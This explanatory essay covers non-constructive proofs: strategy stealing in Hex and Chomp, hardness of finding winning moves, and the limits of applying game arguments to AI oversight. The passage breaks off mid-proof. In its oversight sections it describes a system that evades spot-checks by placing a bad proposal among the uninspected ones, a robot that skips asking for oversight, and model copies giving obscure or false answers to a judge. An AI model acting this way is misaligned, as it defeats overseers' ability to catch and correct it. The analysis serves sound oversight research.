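# Non-constructive existence proofs for safe AI policies

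## What it means to prove that a safe policy exists

An existence proof shows that something with a stated property exists. Many such proofs include the thing itself or a method for making it. A non-constructive proof shows that the thing must exist without providing it or a usable way of finding it. The mathematician Hermann Weyl complained that such proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*).

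The best-known examples come from game theory. The strategy-stealing argument, for instance, shows that the first player in certain board games can force a win, without identifying the winning moves. A similar proof in AI safety might show that a system has some safe way to behave, or that people have some adequate way to oversee it, without identifying either one. How reassuring such a proof would be depends on exactly what it establishes.

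### A robot and a room

A policy is a complete rule that specifies what a system does in every situation that can arise. For example, a hospital delivery robot must never enter the MRI room, because the scanner's magnet attracts steel. Its policy covers every junction and locked door, at any battery level. Programmers can write such a rule by hand. In a learned system, the rule comes from training on data or reward, so there is no written instruction that shows what the robot will do at a junction it has not encountered before.

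Game theorists call the same object a strategy. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) defines a strategy as a function that assigns a move to every position where the player has to move, even positions that the player's own earlier moves rule out. A winning strategy is one that wins whatever the opponent does.

A safety property is a condition on what the policy does. "Never enter the scanner room" is a strict condition. Research on safe reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward under constraints, often uses a softer kind. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) attaches costs to actions and calls a policy safe if its expected cost stays at or below a threshold. If entering the scanner room costs 1 and ends the run, and everything else costs 0, the expected cost of a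 run is the probability that the robot enters the room.

A policy can be safe without being useful. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) points out that real applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. For example, a robot that stays in its charging bay never enters the scanner room, but it also delivers no parcels. A worthwhile proof would show that some policy makes the deliveries and stays out of the room. For the robot, "safe" will mean doing both.

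### One of two policies is safe

Suppose the corridor ends in two unmarked doors, one leading to the ward and the other to the scanner room, and the hospital has lost the floor plan. Policy East always takes the east door, and policy West always takes the west one. A short proof shows that one of them is safe. The ward is either behind the east door or not. If it is, East is safe. If not, the ward is behind the west door, and West is safe.

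Nothing is wrong with this proof, but nobody can read off from it which policy to install. Mathematics has a well-worn example of the same shape, which *Constructive Mathematics* also gives: there are irrational numbers a and b such that a to the power b is rational. Consider √2 raised to the power √2. If that number is rational, take a and b both equal to √2. If it is irrational, take it as a and take √2 as b; then a to the power b is √2 squared, which is 2. One of the two pairs must work, and the argument does not settle which. (The number is in fact irrational, but showing that takes a much deeper theorem.)

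Constructive mathematicians accept a proof of "P or Q" only if it proves P or proves Q, and a proof of "there is an x" only if it shows how to produce x. They accept a proof by contradiction that something is false, such as the proof that √2 is not rational, which assumes that it is rational and derives an absurdity. But they don't accept the step from "it is absurd that no such x exists" to "such an x exists", because deriving the absurdity may not provide any information about how to find x.

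The proof guarantees that one of the two policies is safe, but the hospital needs to know which one. If the scanner is behind the east door, a robot running East drives into it on the first delivery. Choosing by coin toss does not help, because one policy has cost 0 and the other has cost 1, so the expected cost is 1/2, far above any threshold a hospital would accept. If the robot tossed a coin before every run and could keep running after a collision, its chance of ten safe runs in a row would be 1 in 1,024.

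### A reply to every opponent, or one policy for all of them

In rock-paper-scissors every move has a reply that beats it. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, rock beats scissors. But no single move beats all three. The two statements use the same words in a different order:

- For every move the opponent can make, there is a move that beats it. (True.)
- There is a move that beats every move the opponent can make. (False.)

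"There is a move that beats every opposing move" is a stronger statement than "for every opposing move, there is a move that beats it," because the first implies the second. Only the weaker kind of statement is true of the hospital, where each possible floor plan has a safe policy, East or West, but neither policy is safe on both plans.

The two statements differ in what the player knows before choosing. A player who sees the opponent's move first can win every time with a single rule, which is to play whatever beats it. Apt and Simon illustrate this with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Neither player has a winning strategy when both choose at once, but the player who wants a mismatch can always win by moving second and seeing the first coin. Similarly, if the doors have windows, a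 robot with a camera can look through the glass and take the door to the ward, and this single policy is safe on both plans.

Randomising is another way round the problem, but a poor one for safety because its guarantee covers only average results. A player who picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability does equally well on average against every opponent. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 generalises this to finite two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the players may randomise and only average results count, it doesn't matter who commits first. For a robot that cannot see through the doors, tossing a coin is the best policy against the worst floor plan, but it still puts the robot in the scanner room half the time.

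### Backward induction

The weaker statement implies the stronger one in finite games with perfect information and no draws. In these games, play always ends, the players take turns and see every earlier move, and somebody wins. One player always has a winning strategy, and backward induction finds it by working from the end of the game to the beginning.

In a game of three moves, a robot wins if it ends in the ward. The robot first enters the north or the south corridor. A porter then locks a door or leaves it open. Finally, the robot must go through a door that is still open, without waiting or turning back. The north corridor has one door to the ward, which the porter may lock. The south corridor has two, and the porter must lock exactly one. Each corridor also has a door that cannot be locked, which leads to the scanner room. The porter represents whatever the designers cannot control,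 and they assume he will make the move that is worst for the robot.

| Position | Who moves | Options | Who can force a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, ward door open | Robot | Ward or scanner room | Robot |
| North, ward door locked | Robot | Scanner room only | Porter |
| South, left ward door locked | Robot | Right ward door or scanner room | Robot |
| South, right ward door locked | Robot | Left ward door or scanner room | Robot |
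| North corridor | Porter | Lock the door or leave it | Porter |
| South corridor | Porter | Lock left or lock right | Robot |
| Start | Robot | North or south | Robot |

The first four rows follow directly from the endings, and the two corridor rows follow from those four. The porter wins in the north corridor because one of his options wins for him, and the robot wins in the south corridor because both of the porter's options leave the robot winning. The row for the start follows from the two corridor rows. The table therefore gives the robot's winning strategy, which is to go south and then take whichever ward door is still open.

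The general proof uses the same labelling. Once all of a position's successors have labels, the position can be labelled too. If some successor is a win for the player to move, the position is also a win for that player, who can move there and then follow the winning strategy. If every successor is a win for the opponent, so is the position. Because the game is finite, repeating this step gives every position, including the start, exactly one label. Apt and Simon prove this by induction on the size of the tree and note that the players need not alternate. When draws are possible, as in chess, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw.

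It follows that in these games the order of "for every" and "there is" doesn't matter. If the robot has a winning reply to every strategy of the porter's, then the porter has no winning strategy, so the robot must have one, and a winning strategy works against everything the porter can do. The argument fails when moves are hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* describes a two-move game in which one player secretly picks 0 or 1 and the other tries to name the same number. Neither player has a winning strategy.

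The theorem is usually named after Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. But Schwalbe and Walker (1997) found in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* that he did not use backward induction, which seems to appear first in the 1944 book by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Zermelo also wrote that his considerations, in Schwalbe and Walker's translation, "do not deal with any method of practical play".

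Backward induction can work out who wins, but the game tree grows fast. Ten options at each of forty moves give 10^40 endings. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of how hard games are for computers, explain that for many games of bounded length an exhaustive search needs only a reasonable amount of memory but may take exponential time. So we can know that one player has a winning strategy without having a practical way to find out which player it is. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, take any such game and add a move at the beginning, in which the first player chooses which side to play. The first player can now always win, since one of the sides has a winning strategy, but choosing the right side is exactly as hard as working out who wins the original game. This is like the example of the hospital's two doors, except that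 here a long enough calculation would settle which choice is right.

### Five claims

"There is a safe policy" can slide, in conversation and sometimes in argument, into any of these:

1. A safe policy exists.
2. A method would find it.
3. A fast method would find it.
4. People could recognise it if somebody showed it to them.
5. Training would arrive at it.

These claims are distinct, and cases from board games to AI oversight show that some can be true when others are false. But some do imply others. Having a fast method means having a method, and a method that finds a safe policy proves that one exists. If people can recognise a safe policy and the list of candidates is finite, checking each candidate is a method, though it may be hopelessly slow.

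A useful claim that a fast method exists must refer to a method that somebody can write down and that works on a whole family of floor plans. "Fast" means that the running time grows only moderately as the plans get bigger. Without these requirements, the hospital trivially has a fast method already, because one of the two one-line programs "answer East" and "answer West" gives the right answer at once.

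Someone may be able to recognise a right answer but not find one, or the reverse. Bodwin and Grossman mention a circuit that takes n bits and returns n − 1. It has twice as many possible inputs as outputs, so two different inputs must give the same output. Anyone can check a proposed pair by running the circuit twice, but nobody knows a fast method that finds such a pair for every circuit of this kind. A winning first move in a hard game generally has no short certificate, so someone who is told the move still cannot confirm it without searching much of the game tree. In the two-door example, the hospital has both candidates but cannot tell them apart. When the candidates can be any computer programs, every checker that approves only safe programs fails to approve some safe ones, though a different checker may approve those.

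Training adds another difficulty because the system acts while it is still learning. Li and colleagues assume that a strictly safe policy exists, meaning one that satisfies every constraint with room to spare, but note that this does not guarantee safety during learning if the learner does not know the policy. They show that when the learner knows a strictly safe policy, every policy it runs in training is safe with high probability, even if it has to estimate the known policy's costs. When it knows neither the policy nor its costs, it violates the constraints for a while, but the total violation stays below a constant no matter how long training lasts.

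*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) had already made this distinction for systems with a single objective. A known safe policy helps because it gives the learner something safe to do in the first episodes, when it must act but knows almost nothing about the costs. Bounded violation may be tolerable when the constraint is a budget, but even one violation may be too many when a robot must stay out of the area around an MRI scanner.

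Those algorithms treat safety as a constraint. Another common approach adds it to the reward as one more objective. Li and colleagues point out that this does not in general guarantee safety, because the result depends on the weights. Suppose a short cut through the scanner room saves the robot time worth three points, and the designers set the penalty for entering at two points. The long way round is safe, and anyone can find it on a plan and recognise that it is safe. A robot trained to maximise points will still learn to take the short cut. If the penalty is four points, it will learn to take the long way round, although the set of safe policies has not changed.

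## Hex and Chomp: proving a win without finding the winning move

Mathematicians have known since the 1940s that the first player in the board game Hex can always win, but nobody has found a winning strategy for the standard board. The proof, the original strategy-stealing argument, shows that the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead. Chomp, a game about eating a chocolate bar, has a similar proof that works for a different reason.

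### The rules of Hex

Two players, Alice and Bob, play Hex on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11. Alice moves first and plays red, and Bob plays blue. They take turns putting a stone of their own colour on any empty cell, and the stones never move or leave the board. Alice wins if a chain of red stones connects the top edge to the bottom, and Bob wins if a blue chain connects left to right. The Danish poet and scientist Piet Hein introduced the game in 1942, and John Nash reinvented it a few years later as a graduate student at Princeton.

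On a 3×3 board Alice wins by taking the centre. The centre touches two cells of the top row, so if Bob takes one of them, Alice takes the other. The same is true of the bottom row, so Alice has a complete policy that wins whatever Bob does.

### Nash's proof

The proof that Alice can win on a board of any size needs four premises:

1. The game is finite, and both players see everything. An 11×11 board is full after 121 moves.
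2. There are no draws. On a full board, take all the red stones connected to the top edge. If they reach the bottom, Alice has won. If they don't, the blue stones along their border form a chain from left to right, and Bob has won.
3. The sides are symmetric. Reflecting the board and swapping the colours turns any strategy for Bob into one for Alice.
4. An extra stone never hurts the player who owns it.

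*A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) justifies the last premise. If Alice's strategy later calls for the cell with the extra stone, she already has it and can put her new stone somewhere else. If the strategy never calls for that cell, the extra stone makes no difference.

Now suppose that Bob has a winning strategy. Alice places her first stone anywhere and then pretends it isn't there. After Bob moves, she is in the position of a second player answering an opening move. The sides are symmetric, so she can follow a reflected version of Bob's strategy. If it ever requires a move where her spare stone already lies, she plays anywhere else, and that new stone becomes the spare. The spare stone cannot hurt her, so she wins. But Bob's strategy was supposed to win against any play, and both players cannot win the same game, so Bob has no winning strategy.

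Backward induction shows that in a finite game where both players see everything, either Alice can force a win, Bob can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) sets out Nash's proof as an elimination of the last two cases. The stealing argument rules out a forced win for Bob, and the geometry of the board rules out a draw, so Alice can force a win.

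Alice can't follow the part of the argument that resembles a policy. It has her play anywhere and then copy Bob's winning strategy, but Bob has no winning strategy to copy. Some opening moves also lose, such as a stone in either of the two sharp corners of a 2×2 board.

Nash's argument depends on each of its premises. In tic-tac-toe the sides are symmetric and an extra mark never hurts, but draws are possible, so the argument shows only that the second player cannot force a win. It fails in chess, where a player who has to move is sometimes worse off than one who could pass. Symmetry fails in Hex on a board with one more column than rows, where the player with the shorter distance to cross can always win, even when moving second. The engineer Claude Shannon found a strategy for doing so, which pairs up the cells so that every move by the opponent has a ready answer. Anyone who applies Nash's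 argument to another setting, such as a person overseeing an AI, has to check all four premises there.

### How much of Hex has been solved

Computer searches have found explicit winning strategies on small boards. *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) reports that researchers know every winning opening on boards up to 9×9 and four winning openings on the 10×10 board. Solving an empty board requires only one winning opening with answers to everything that can follow it, so 10×10 counts as solved. No winning strategy was yet known for the original 11×11 board when *Quixo Is Solved* (2020) reviewed the field. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, July 2026) still described explicit winning strategies as known only for relatively small boards.

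Game researchers call the 11×11 board "ultra-weakly solved", meaning they know who wins but not how. It has about 2.4 × 10^56 possible positions. But if Alice may open with two stones instead of one on this board, she has an explicit winning strategy that a computer can run quickly. On larger boards, roughly one opening stone for every six rows is enough for such a strategy.

Some questions about Hex are hard to answer even on a tiny board. A red chain on a 5×5 board needs at least five stones, but Bob can force detours. Casco and colleagues proved that the shortest chain Alice can guarantee there has seven stones, as Campbell had conjectured in 2004. They went through her opening moves by hand and showed how Bob can lengthen the chain each time. So a person can sometimes prove useful facts about every winning strategy without searching the whole game, but such results have come slowly.

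### Chomp

A Chomp board is a rectangular chocolate bar whose top-left square is poisoned. Two players take turns eating a square along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses. Somebody has to eat it eventually, so the game is finite and has no draws.

Alice, who bites first, can win on every bar larger than a single square. Her smallest possible bite takes only the bottom-right corner square. Either this bite wins or Bob has a winning reply. If Bob has a winning reply, Alice could have made that bite first. It would have removed the corner square too and left the same bar, so it would have won for her.

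This proof relies on the fact that every bite includes the corner square. It doesn't need the premise that an extra move never hurts, which is false in Chomp because a bad bite can lose the game. Alice can either bite only the corner or open with Bob's best reply to that bite, and one of the two must win. Bodwin and Grossman express this argument as the formula "X or not X", which is always true, where X is the statement that the player to move wins once the corner is gone. If X is false, Alice wins by biting only the corner, and if X is true, she wins by opening with the bite that would win from that position. Bodwin and Grossman leave open whether any natural game needs a more complicated formula of this kind.

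For some bars, we know a winning first bite. On a bar with two rows, Alice can always win by biting off the corner square. This leaves the bottom row one square shorter than the top row, and she can restore that difference after each of Bob's bites until only the poison is left for him. On a square bar of at least 2×2, she bites the square diagonally next to the poison, which leaves an L with two equal arms. She then copies each of Bob's bites on the opposite arm.

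On a bar of three rows and four columns, neither rule applies. The winning bite takes the 2×2 block in the bottom-right corner, leaving a top row of four squares and two rows of two. Bob then has seven bites that avoid the poison. Alice can answer each by leaving an L with equal arms, a two-row bar with its corner missing (possibly turned on its side), or the poison alone, and she knows how to win from all of those. Biting off only the corner square would lose, because Bob could then eat the rest of the 2×2 block.

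| Bar | Winning first bite | How one finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Two rows, any length from two | The corner square | General rule |
| Square, 2×2 or larger | Everything outside the top row and left column | General rule |
| 3 rows × 4 columns | A block of 2 rows and 2 columns | Working through the positions |
| 3 rows × 5 columns | The last two squares of the bottom row | Working through the positions |
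| 3 rows × 6 columns | A block of 2 rows and 3 columns | Working through the positions |

The three-row bars in the table are small enough to work out by hand. For larger bars, a computer can label every position by backward induction. It can easily handle the roughly 350,000 positions of a 10×11 bar, but a 20×21 bar has about 270 billion, and the number grows exponentially with the bar's dimensions. Alice has a winning bite on a 100×101 bar, but finding it by this method is infeasible.

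### Choosing a side

Moving first is an advantage in Hex, so regular players usually add a swap rule, which lets Bob take over Alice's side after she places her first stone. Bob now has a guaranteed win, because one of the two sides has a winning strategy once the stone is on the board, and he can choose that side. He can look up whether her opening wins on a 9×9 board, but on an 11×11 board he will often have to guess.

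Bodwin and Grossman's "choose your side" game can be built from any game without draws by letting the first player pick a role before play begins. The proof that she can win takes two lines, however complicated the original game is, but it doesn't help her find out which role to pick.

So a strategy-stealing proof can give arbitrarily little help in finding the winning move. But the example is artificial, because all of its difficulty comes from the game embedded in it. Bodwin and Grossman therefore asked whether the winning move is still hard to find in the kinds of games people actually use these proofs for.

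### Why finding the winning move is hard

Their measure of difficulty is PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows only as a polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the size n of the problem. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in PSPACE. Nobody knows a fast method for any PSPACE-hard problem.

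Bodwin and Grossman study symmetric Maker-Maker games, which include Hex. Two players take turns claiming elements from a finite set, and each player has a list of winning sets. The first to complete a set from their own list wins. The two lists must be the same, at least after relabelling the elements. In Hex, the elements are cells and the winning sets are chains. In tic-tac-toe, the winning sets are the eight lines. Nash's argument shows that the second player cannot force a win in any of these games. Bodwin and Grossman proved that finding an optimal first move is PSPACE-hard, even for games that cannot end in a draw and in which both players have the same winning sets.

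Bodwin and Grossman start from Stefan Reisch's 1981 proof that deciding who wins from a partly filled Hex board is PSPACE-complete. That theorem alone does not make it hard to find a winning opening. The difficult positions are generally lopsided, so strategy stealing does not apply to them, and a good player starting from an empty board might never reach one. Bodwin and Grossman therefore had to build a symmetric game around an arbitrary Hex position, so that the winning first move in the new game would reveal who wins the original position.

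Call the position Q, with Red to move. A natural first attempt takes the empty cells of Q and adds two new elements, r and b. Alice and Bob then have the same three ways to win:

- collect r and enough cells to complete a red connection in Q;
- collect b and enough cells to complete a blue connection in Q;
- collect both r and b.

Claiming r amounts to choosing the red side. If Alice claims r, Bob must claim b at once, or she will take it and win. Alice then makes the next move in Q, as Red. If she claims b instead, Bob must claim r, and she makes the next move in Q as Blue.

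One copy of Q is not enough because Alice moves first in it whichever colour she picks, and in many Hex positions whoever moves next can win. If Q is such a position, Alice can win with either r or b, so a method that returns b does not show whether Red would have won Q.

The repair uses two identical copies of Q. The player with r needs a red connection on only one copy, whereas the player with b needs a blue connection on both. A player who holds both r and b still wins.

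Suppose Blue wins Q even though Red moves first. Alice claims b, and Bob has to take r. She then claims any cell, which cannot hurt her. After that, whenever Bob plays on either copy, she answers on the same copy with Blue's winning strategy, so she ends up with a blue connection on both.

Suppose instead that Red wins Q by moving first. If Alice claims b, Bob takes r. Alice can then move first on only one of the two copies. Bob moves first on the other copy as Red and wins, so b is a losing choice.

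| Position Q | First choice with one copy | First choice with two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Blue wins even if Red moves first | b wins, r loses | b wins, r loses |
| Whoever moves first wins | Both r and b win | r wins, b loses |
| Red wins even if Blue moves first | r wins, b loses | r wins, b loses |

With two copies, b is Alice's only winning move if Blue wins Q, and otherwise it doesn't win. A fast method for finding a winning first move for her would therefore give a fast way to decide who wins any Hex position, and so to solve any problem in PSPACE. The new game also has no draws. If neither player holds both r and b, each copy ends with a red or a blue connection. The player with r wins if at least one connection is red, and the player with b wins if both are blue.

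The proof for games like Chomp is shorter. In a poset game, the elements have an order, a player who takes an element also removes everything below it, and a player with nothing left to take loses. Chomp is a poset game in which the corner square is below all the others. Daniel Grier proved in 2013 that deciding who wins an arbitrary poset game is PSPACE-complete. Bodwin and Grossman add a new element m below everything else. If Alice takes only m, Bob moves first in the original game, so she wins exactly when the first player loses that game. In that case, her other moves all lose, because each one also removes m and leaves a position that a losing first move in the original game could have reached. The winning move in the enlarged game therefore again shows who wins the original one.

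### What remains open for Hex and Chomp themselves

These theorems are about large families of games, and a particular game in a hard family can be easy. In the clique game, players claim lines between points, and the first to own every line within some group of k points wins. Finding a winning first move is easy when one exists, because all the lines are equivalent at the start.

There may still be a simple rule for winning Hex and Chomp from the starting position. Hex has only one starting position for each board size, which leaves little room to encode arbitrary hard problems. Bodwin and Grossman point out that proving this version PSPACE-hard would also prove that either P equals NP or NP differs from PSPACE, and either result would be a breakthrough. (P is the class of problems a computer can solve fast, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check fast.) Demaine and Hearn list finding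 a manageable description of the first player's winning strategy in Hex as an open problem.

For each board size, there might also be a small circuit that plays Hex perfectly, even if finding the circuit is hard. A compact policy would then exist and run quickly, but nobody would have a fast way to produce it. Bodwin and Grossman leave this possibility open too.

### Checking a move that somebody else proposes

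A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute, so the grid serves as a short certificate. A winning move in a game usually has no such certificate. To confirm that Alice's opening on the 11×11 board wins, we need an answer to each of Bob's 120 replies, then to each of his 118 next replies, and so on. Bob's first three moves alone allow more than 1.6 million sequences.

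Some strategies have enough structure to give a short proof that a move wins. The two pairs of cells on the 3×3 board prove this for the centre opening, and the L-shaped bar proves it for Alice's first bite on any square Chomp board. If every winning move in these hard families had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, then NP would equal PSPACE, which most complexity theorists doubt. Winning a thousand games with a move doesn't prove that the move is winning, because the opponents may all have missed the refutation.

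A player with limited time may not be able to use a winning strategy. Bodwin and Grossman illustrate this with a game in which Alice writes down a circuit that outputs yes or no for each input. Bob wins immediately if he names an input that gives yes. If he fails, Alice wins by naming one herself, and if she fails too, Bob wins. Bob has a winning strategy, which is to name such an input if one exists and any input otherwise. But Alice can choose a secret input, scramble it with a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and write a circuit that outputs yes only for inputs with the same scrambled result. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Bob cannot find such an input in a reasonable time, so Alice can then name her secret input and win.

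In Hex, an extra stone never hurts, so moving first remains an advantage even for players who can't calculate very far. This reasoning doesn't apply to Chomp, where a wrong first bite may give the win away.

### What the hardness results assume

The conclusion that no fast method exists assumes that P differs from PSPACE, which nobody has proved. If the two were equal, a computer could find the winning moves in all these games fast. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, so a proof that P differs from NP would also prove that P differs from PSPACE. P could still differ from PSPACE even if P equalled NP.

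AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, n. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The algorithm is faster than researchers had thought possible, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it does not put 3SAT in P. Bodwin and Grossman's theorems do not use the hypothesis, but its refutation undermines arguments that would have relied on it to specify more exactly how long the search must take.

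In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P differs from NP. The proof shows that circuits that can only add and multiply must grow faster than any polynomial to compute the permanent, a quantity defined like the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs. Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explains that this does not separate P from NP, because circuits restricted to algebra could be much weaker than general computation. He describes P versus NP as still "far out of reach for man or machine". That P differs from PSPACE is a weaker claim, but neither of the autumn's results proves it, so the difficulty of finding a winning move still depends on the same unproved assumption.

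## An overseer and an AI as players: which premises of the argument hold

Overseeing an AI looks a little like playing a board game against it. The AI proposes actions, a person approves or blocks them, and each side's best move depends on what the other will do. But oversight usually lacks all four conditions that Nash's argument for Hex needs, which are symmetric sides, extra moves that never hurt, a winner in every game, and players who see everything. If the argument did carry over, it would prove that the overseer has a strategy that always works, even if nobody could find it.

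### A game of proposals

Suppose a learned system steers the hospital's delivery robot, which has ten parcels to deliver in a day. For each parcel, the system proposes a route. The overseer can approve the route, inspect it before deciding, or stop the robot for the day. The robot follows an approved route at once, and nobody can undo it. The overseer wins if all ten parcels arrive and the robot never enters the scanner room. The system wins if the robot enters the scanner room. If the overseer stops the robot, neither side wins. The system may not be trying to cause an accident, but the game treats it as an opponent because a guarantee should hold however badly the training went.

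*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a related game in which the AI and the human choose simultaneously. The AI either plays, which means acting on its own, or asks. The human either trusts or oversees. She can replace the AI's action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees, and a shutdown is permanent. If the AI plays, its action goes ahead whatever she chose. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible.

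### Swapping the roles

In Hex, Alice can use Bob's strategy because both players have the same kinds of moves. In the delivery game, a strategy for the system is a rule for choosing which route to propose. The overseer never proposes a route, so she could not play that strategy even if she knew it. Overman and Bayati's game has the same mismatch, since the human has no move like "play" that takes effect whatever the other side does.

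The argument can fail even when both sides have the same moves. In the original game of Go, White, who moves second, cannot have a winning strategy, because Black could pass on his first turn and then use it himself. But since the 1930s, White has typically received compensation points for moving second. If she gets 7.5 points, a winning strategy for White only has to keep her from losing on the board by more than 7. Black can still pass and copy it, but this only guarantees that he won't lose on the board by more than 7, and he needs to win by at least 8.

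An overseer and an AI each have advantages of this sort. The AI may know more and work faster, while the overseer can stop it. Strategy stealing gives no way to compare these advantages.

### When an extra move hurts

Slither, which Corey Clark invented in 2010, is a connection game like Hex, but played on a square grid. On each turn a player may shift one of their stones to a neighbouring square, and must then add a new stone. Two stones of the same colour may not touch diagonally unless a third stone of that colour is next to both.

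In *Draws, Zugzwangs, and PSPACE-Completeness in the Slither Connection Game*, Bonnet, Jamain and Saffidine give a 5×5 position in which whoever has to move loses. They note that White would have a winning move if one of her own stones were missing. An extra stone can therefore make a player lose, so Nash's proof fails for Slither at the step where Alice places her first stone anywhere and ignores it.

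Slither satisfies the other premises. Bonnet and colleagues proved that it cannot end in a draw on a rectangular board, so one of the players can force a win. They found no theoretical reason why that could not be the second player. In practice, moving first is such a large advantage that players who use the swap rule recommend taking over the first player's side wherever the first stone was placed. So the conclusion of a strategy-stealing argument may well be true in a game where the argument fails.

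In the delivery game, extra moves can do harm because nobody can undo them. An overseer who opened with an arbitrary move, as Alice does, might approve a route through the scanner room. She might also stop the robot, which would end the game before she could use any stolen strategy.

This premise would hold if the overseer had a harmless way to pass. Claude Shannon observed that if chess players could pass, White could always get at least a draw, by playing a winning first move if there is one and passing if there isn't. A pause button might serve as a pass for the overseer, but only if nothing gets worse while the robot waits. A robot carrying blood to an operating theatre cannot wait long, and one that pauses in front of a fire door is a hazard. Shannon's argument also relies on the symmetry of the starting position, which oversight lacks.

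### When nobody wins, or everybody does

As in tic-tac-toe, the strategy-stealing argument proves less when a game can end in a draw, even if draws are rare. Draws hardly ever happen between real players in the connection games Twixt and Havannah, but because they are possible, *On the Complexity of Connection Games* could prove only that the second player has no forced win.

The matching result for the delivery game would be that the system cannot force an accident. The overseer can guarantee this by stopping the robot at the first proposal, so she doesn't need a clever proof. She wants to know whether she can also get the parcels delivered, and an argument like the one for tic-tac-toe doesn't show whether she can.

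Treating the AI as an opponent is also a worst-case assumption. In many real cases, the overseer and the AI win or lose together. Nash's contradiction then does not arise, because both can have a strategy that guarantees success.

Other kinds of proof are possible when the players have common interests. Overman and Bayati consider games in which a single function tracks how each player's results change when that player changes its policy. They add an assumption about the burden of asking, and prove that if the AI gains by acting on its own more often, the human is no worse off. They treat these conditions as specifications that a designer has to meet by setting the costs and penalties.

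They also tested whether the two sides could learn to cooperate. In a grid world, the AI's original policy took a short cut through lava, and the human could only pick at random among the moves that avoided it. After training, the AI asked near the lava, the human oversaw there, and the AI reached its goal without a safety violation. Training produced a policy that someone can run, though only for a small world in which the overseer could recognise every dangerous step.

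### When the players cannot see everything

Dark Hex is Hex with the opponent's stones hidden. A player who tries an occupied cell learns it is taken and tries another. François Bonnet (2018) classified small boards and found some on which neither player has a winning strategy. On such a board, ruling out a winning strategy for Bob does not show that Alice has one, and both players do best by randomising.

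How much this matters depends on the board size and the rules. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) gives a strategy with which the first player always wins 3×3 Dark Hex, and conjectures that none exists on the 4×4 board. In an "abrupt" version of the 3×3 game, where trying an occupied cell loses the player the turn, the first player wins only about 69% of games when both sides play their best (a value of about 0.38, where 1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss).

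In the delivery game, the overseer may have time to inspect only five of the ten routes. If she keeps her choice secret and the system proposes a single bad route, she misses it half the time. A system that knows her choice can put the bad route among the five she won't inspect, so she misses it every time. Even with secrecy, she has no strategy that guarantees both safety and ten deliveries.

Hidden information can cause harm even when both sides want the same thing. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors detect a failing shelf bracket that the operator cannot see, and the robot does not know how much she values safety over speed.

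The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the proposal is hazardous. A hazardous grasp is worth −840 to her on average and a sound one +430, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and lets the robot go ahead. She would do so even if it asked, unless she took the question as a warning. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall.

Tong's remedy is an agreed rule that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard and that an operator with these preferences stops it whenever it asks. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its operator has these preferences, the rule improves the average result by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 compared with never asking. Unlike Nash's proof, this calculation comes with a policy that both sides can follow. But it assumes that the robot wants to prevent the accident, and a robot with other aims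 could choose not to ask.

### Two copies of one model

The most favourable case for a symmetry argument is a contest between two copies of the same model. Suppose both copies answer the same question for a judge, and each can tell the truth, tell an attractive falsehood, or make an argument too obscure for the judge to check. The judge awards points, and one copy's gain is the other's loss. The table gives invented scores for the copy that chooses the row.

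| | Truth | Falsehood | Obscurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| **Falsehood** | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Obscurity** | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Truth beats falsehood by 2, falsehood beats obscurity by 1, and obscurity beats truth by 3. Swapping the two copies only changes the sign of the score, so the table of scores A satisfies A = −Aᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Game theorists call this a symmetric zero-sum game.

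Its value is always zero, meaning that each copy can guarantee an average score of at least zero and neither can guarantee more. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, derives this from the fact that either player can copy the other. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose both copies choose among the rows with the same probabilities, p. The average score is pᵀAp. A single number does not change when rows and columns are exchanged, so pᵀAp = pᵀAᵀp. But Aᵀ = −A, so pᵀAp = −pᵀAp, and the score must be 0.
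2. Whatever probabilities one copy settles on, the other can therefore match them and average 0. So neither copy can hold the other below 0.
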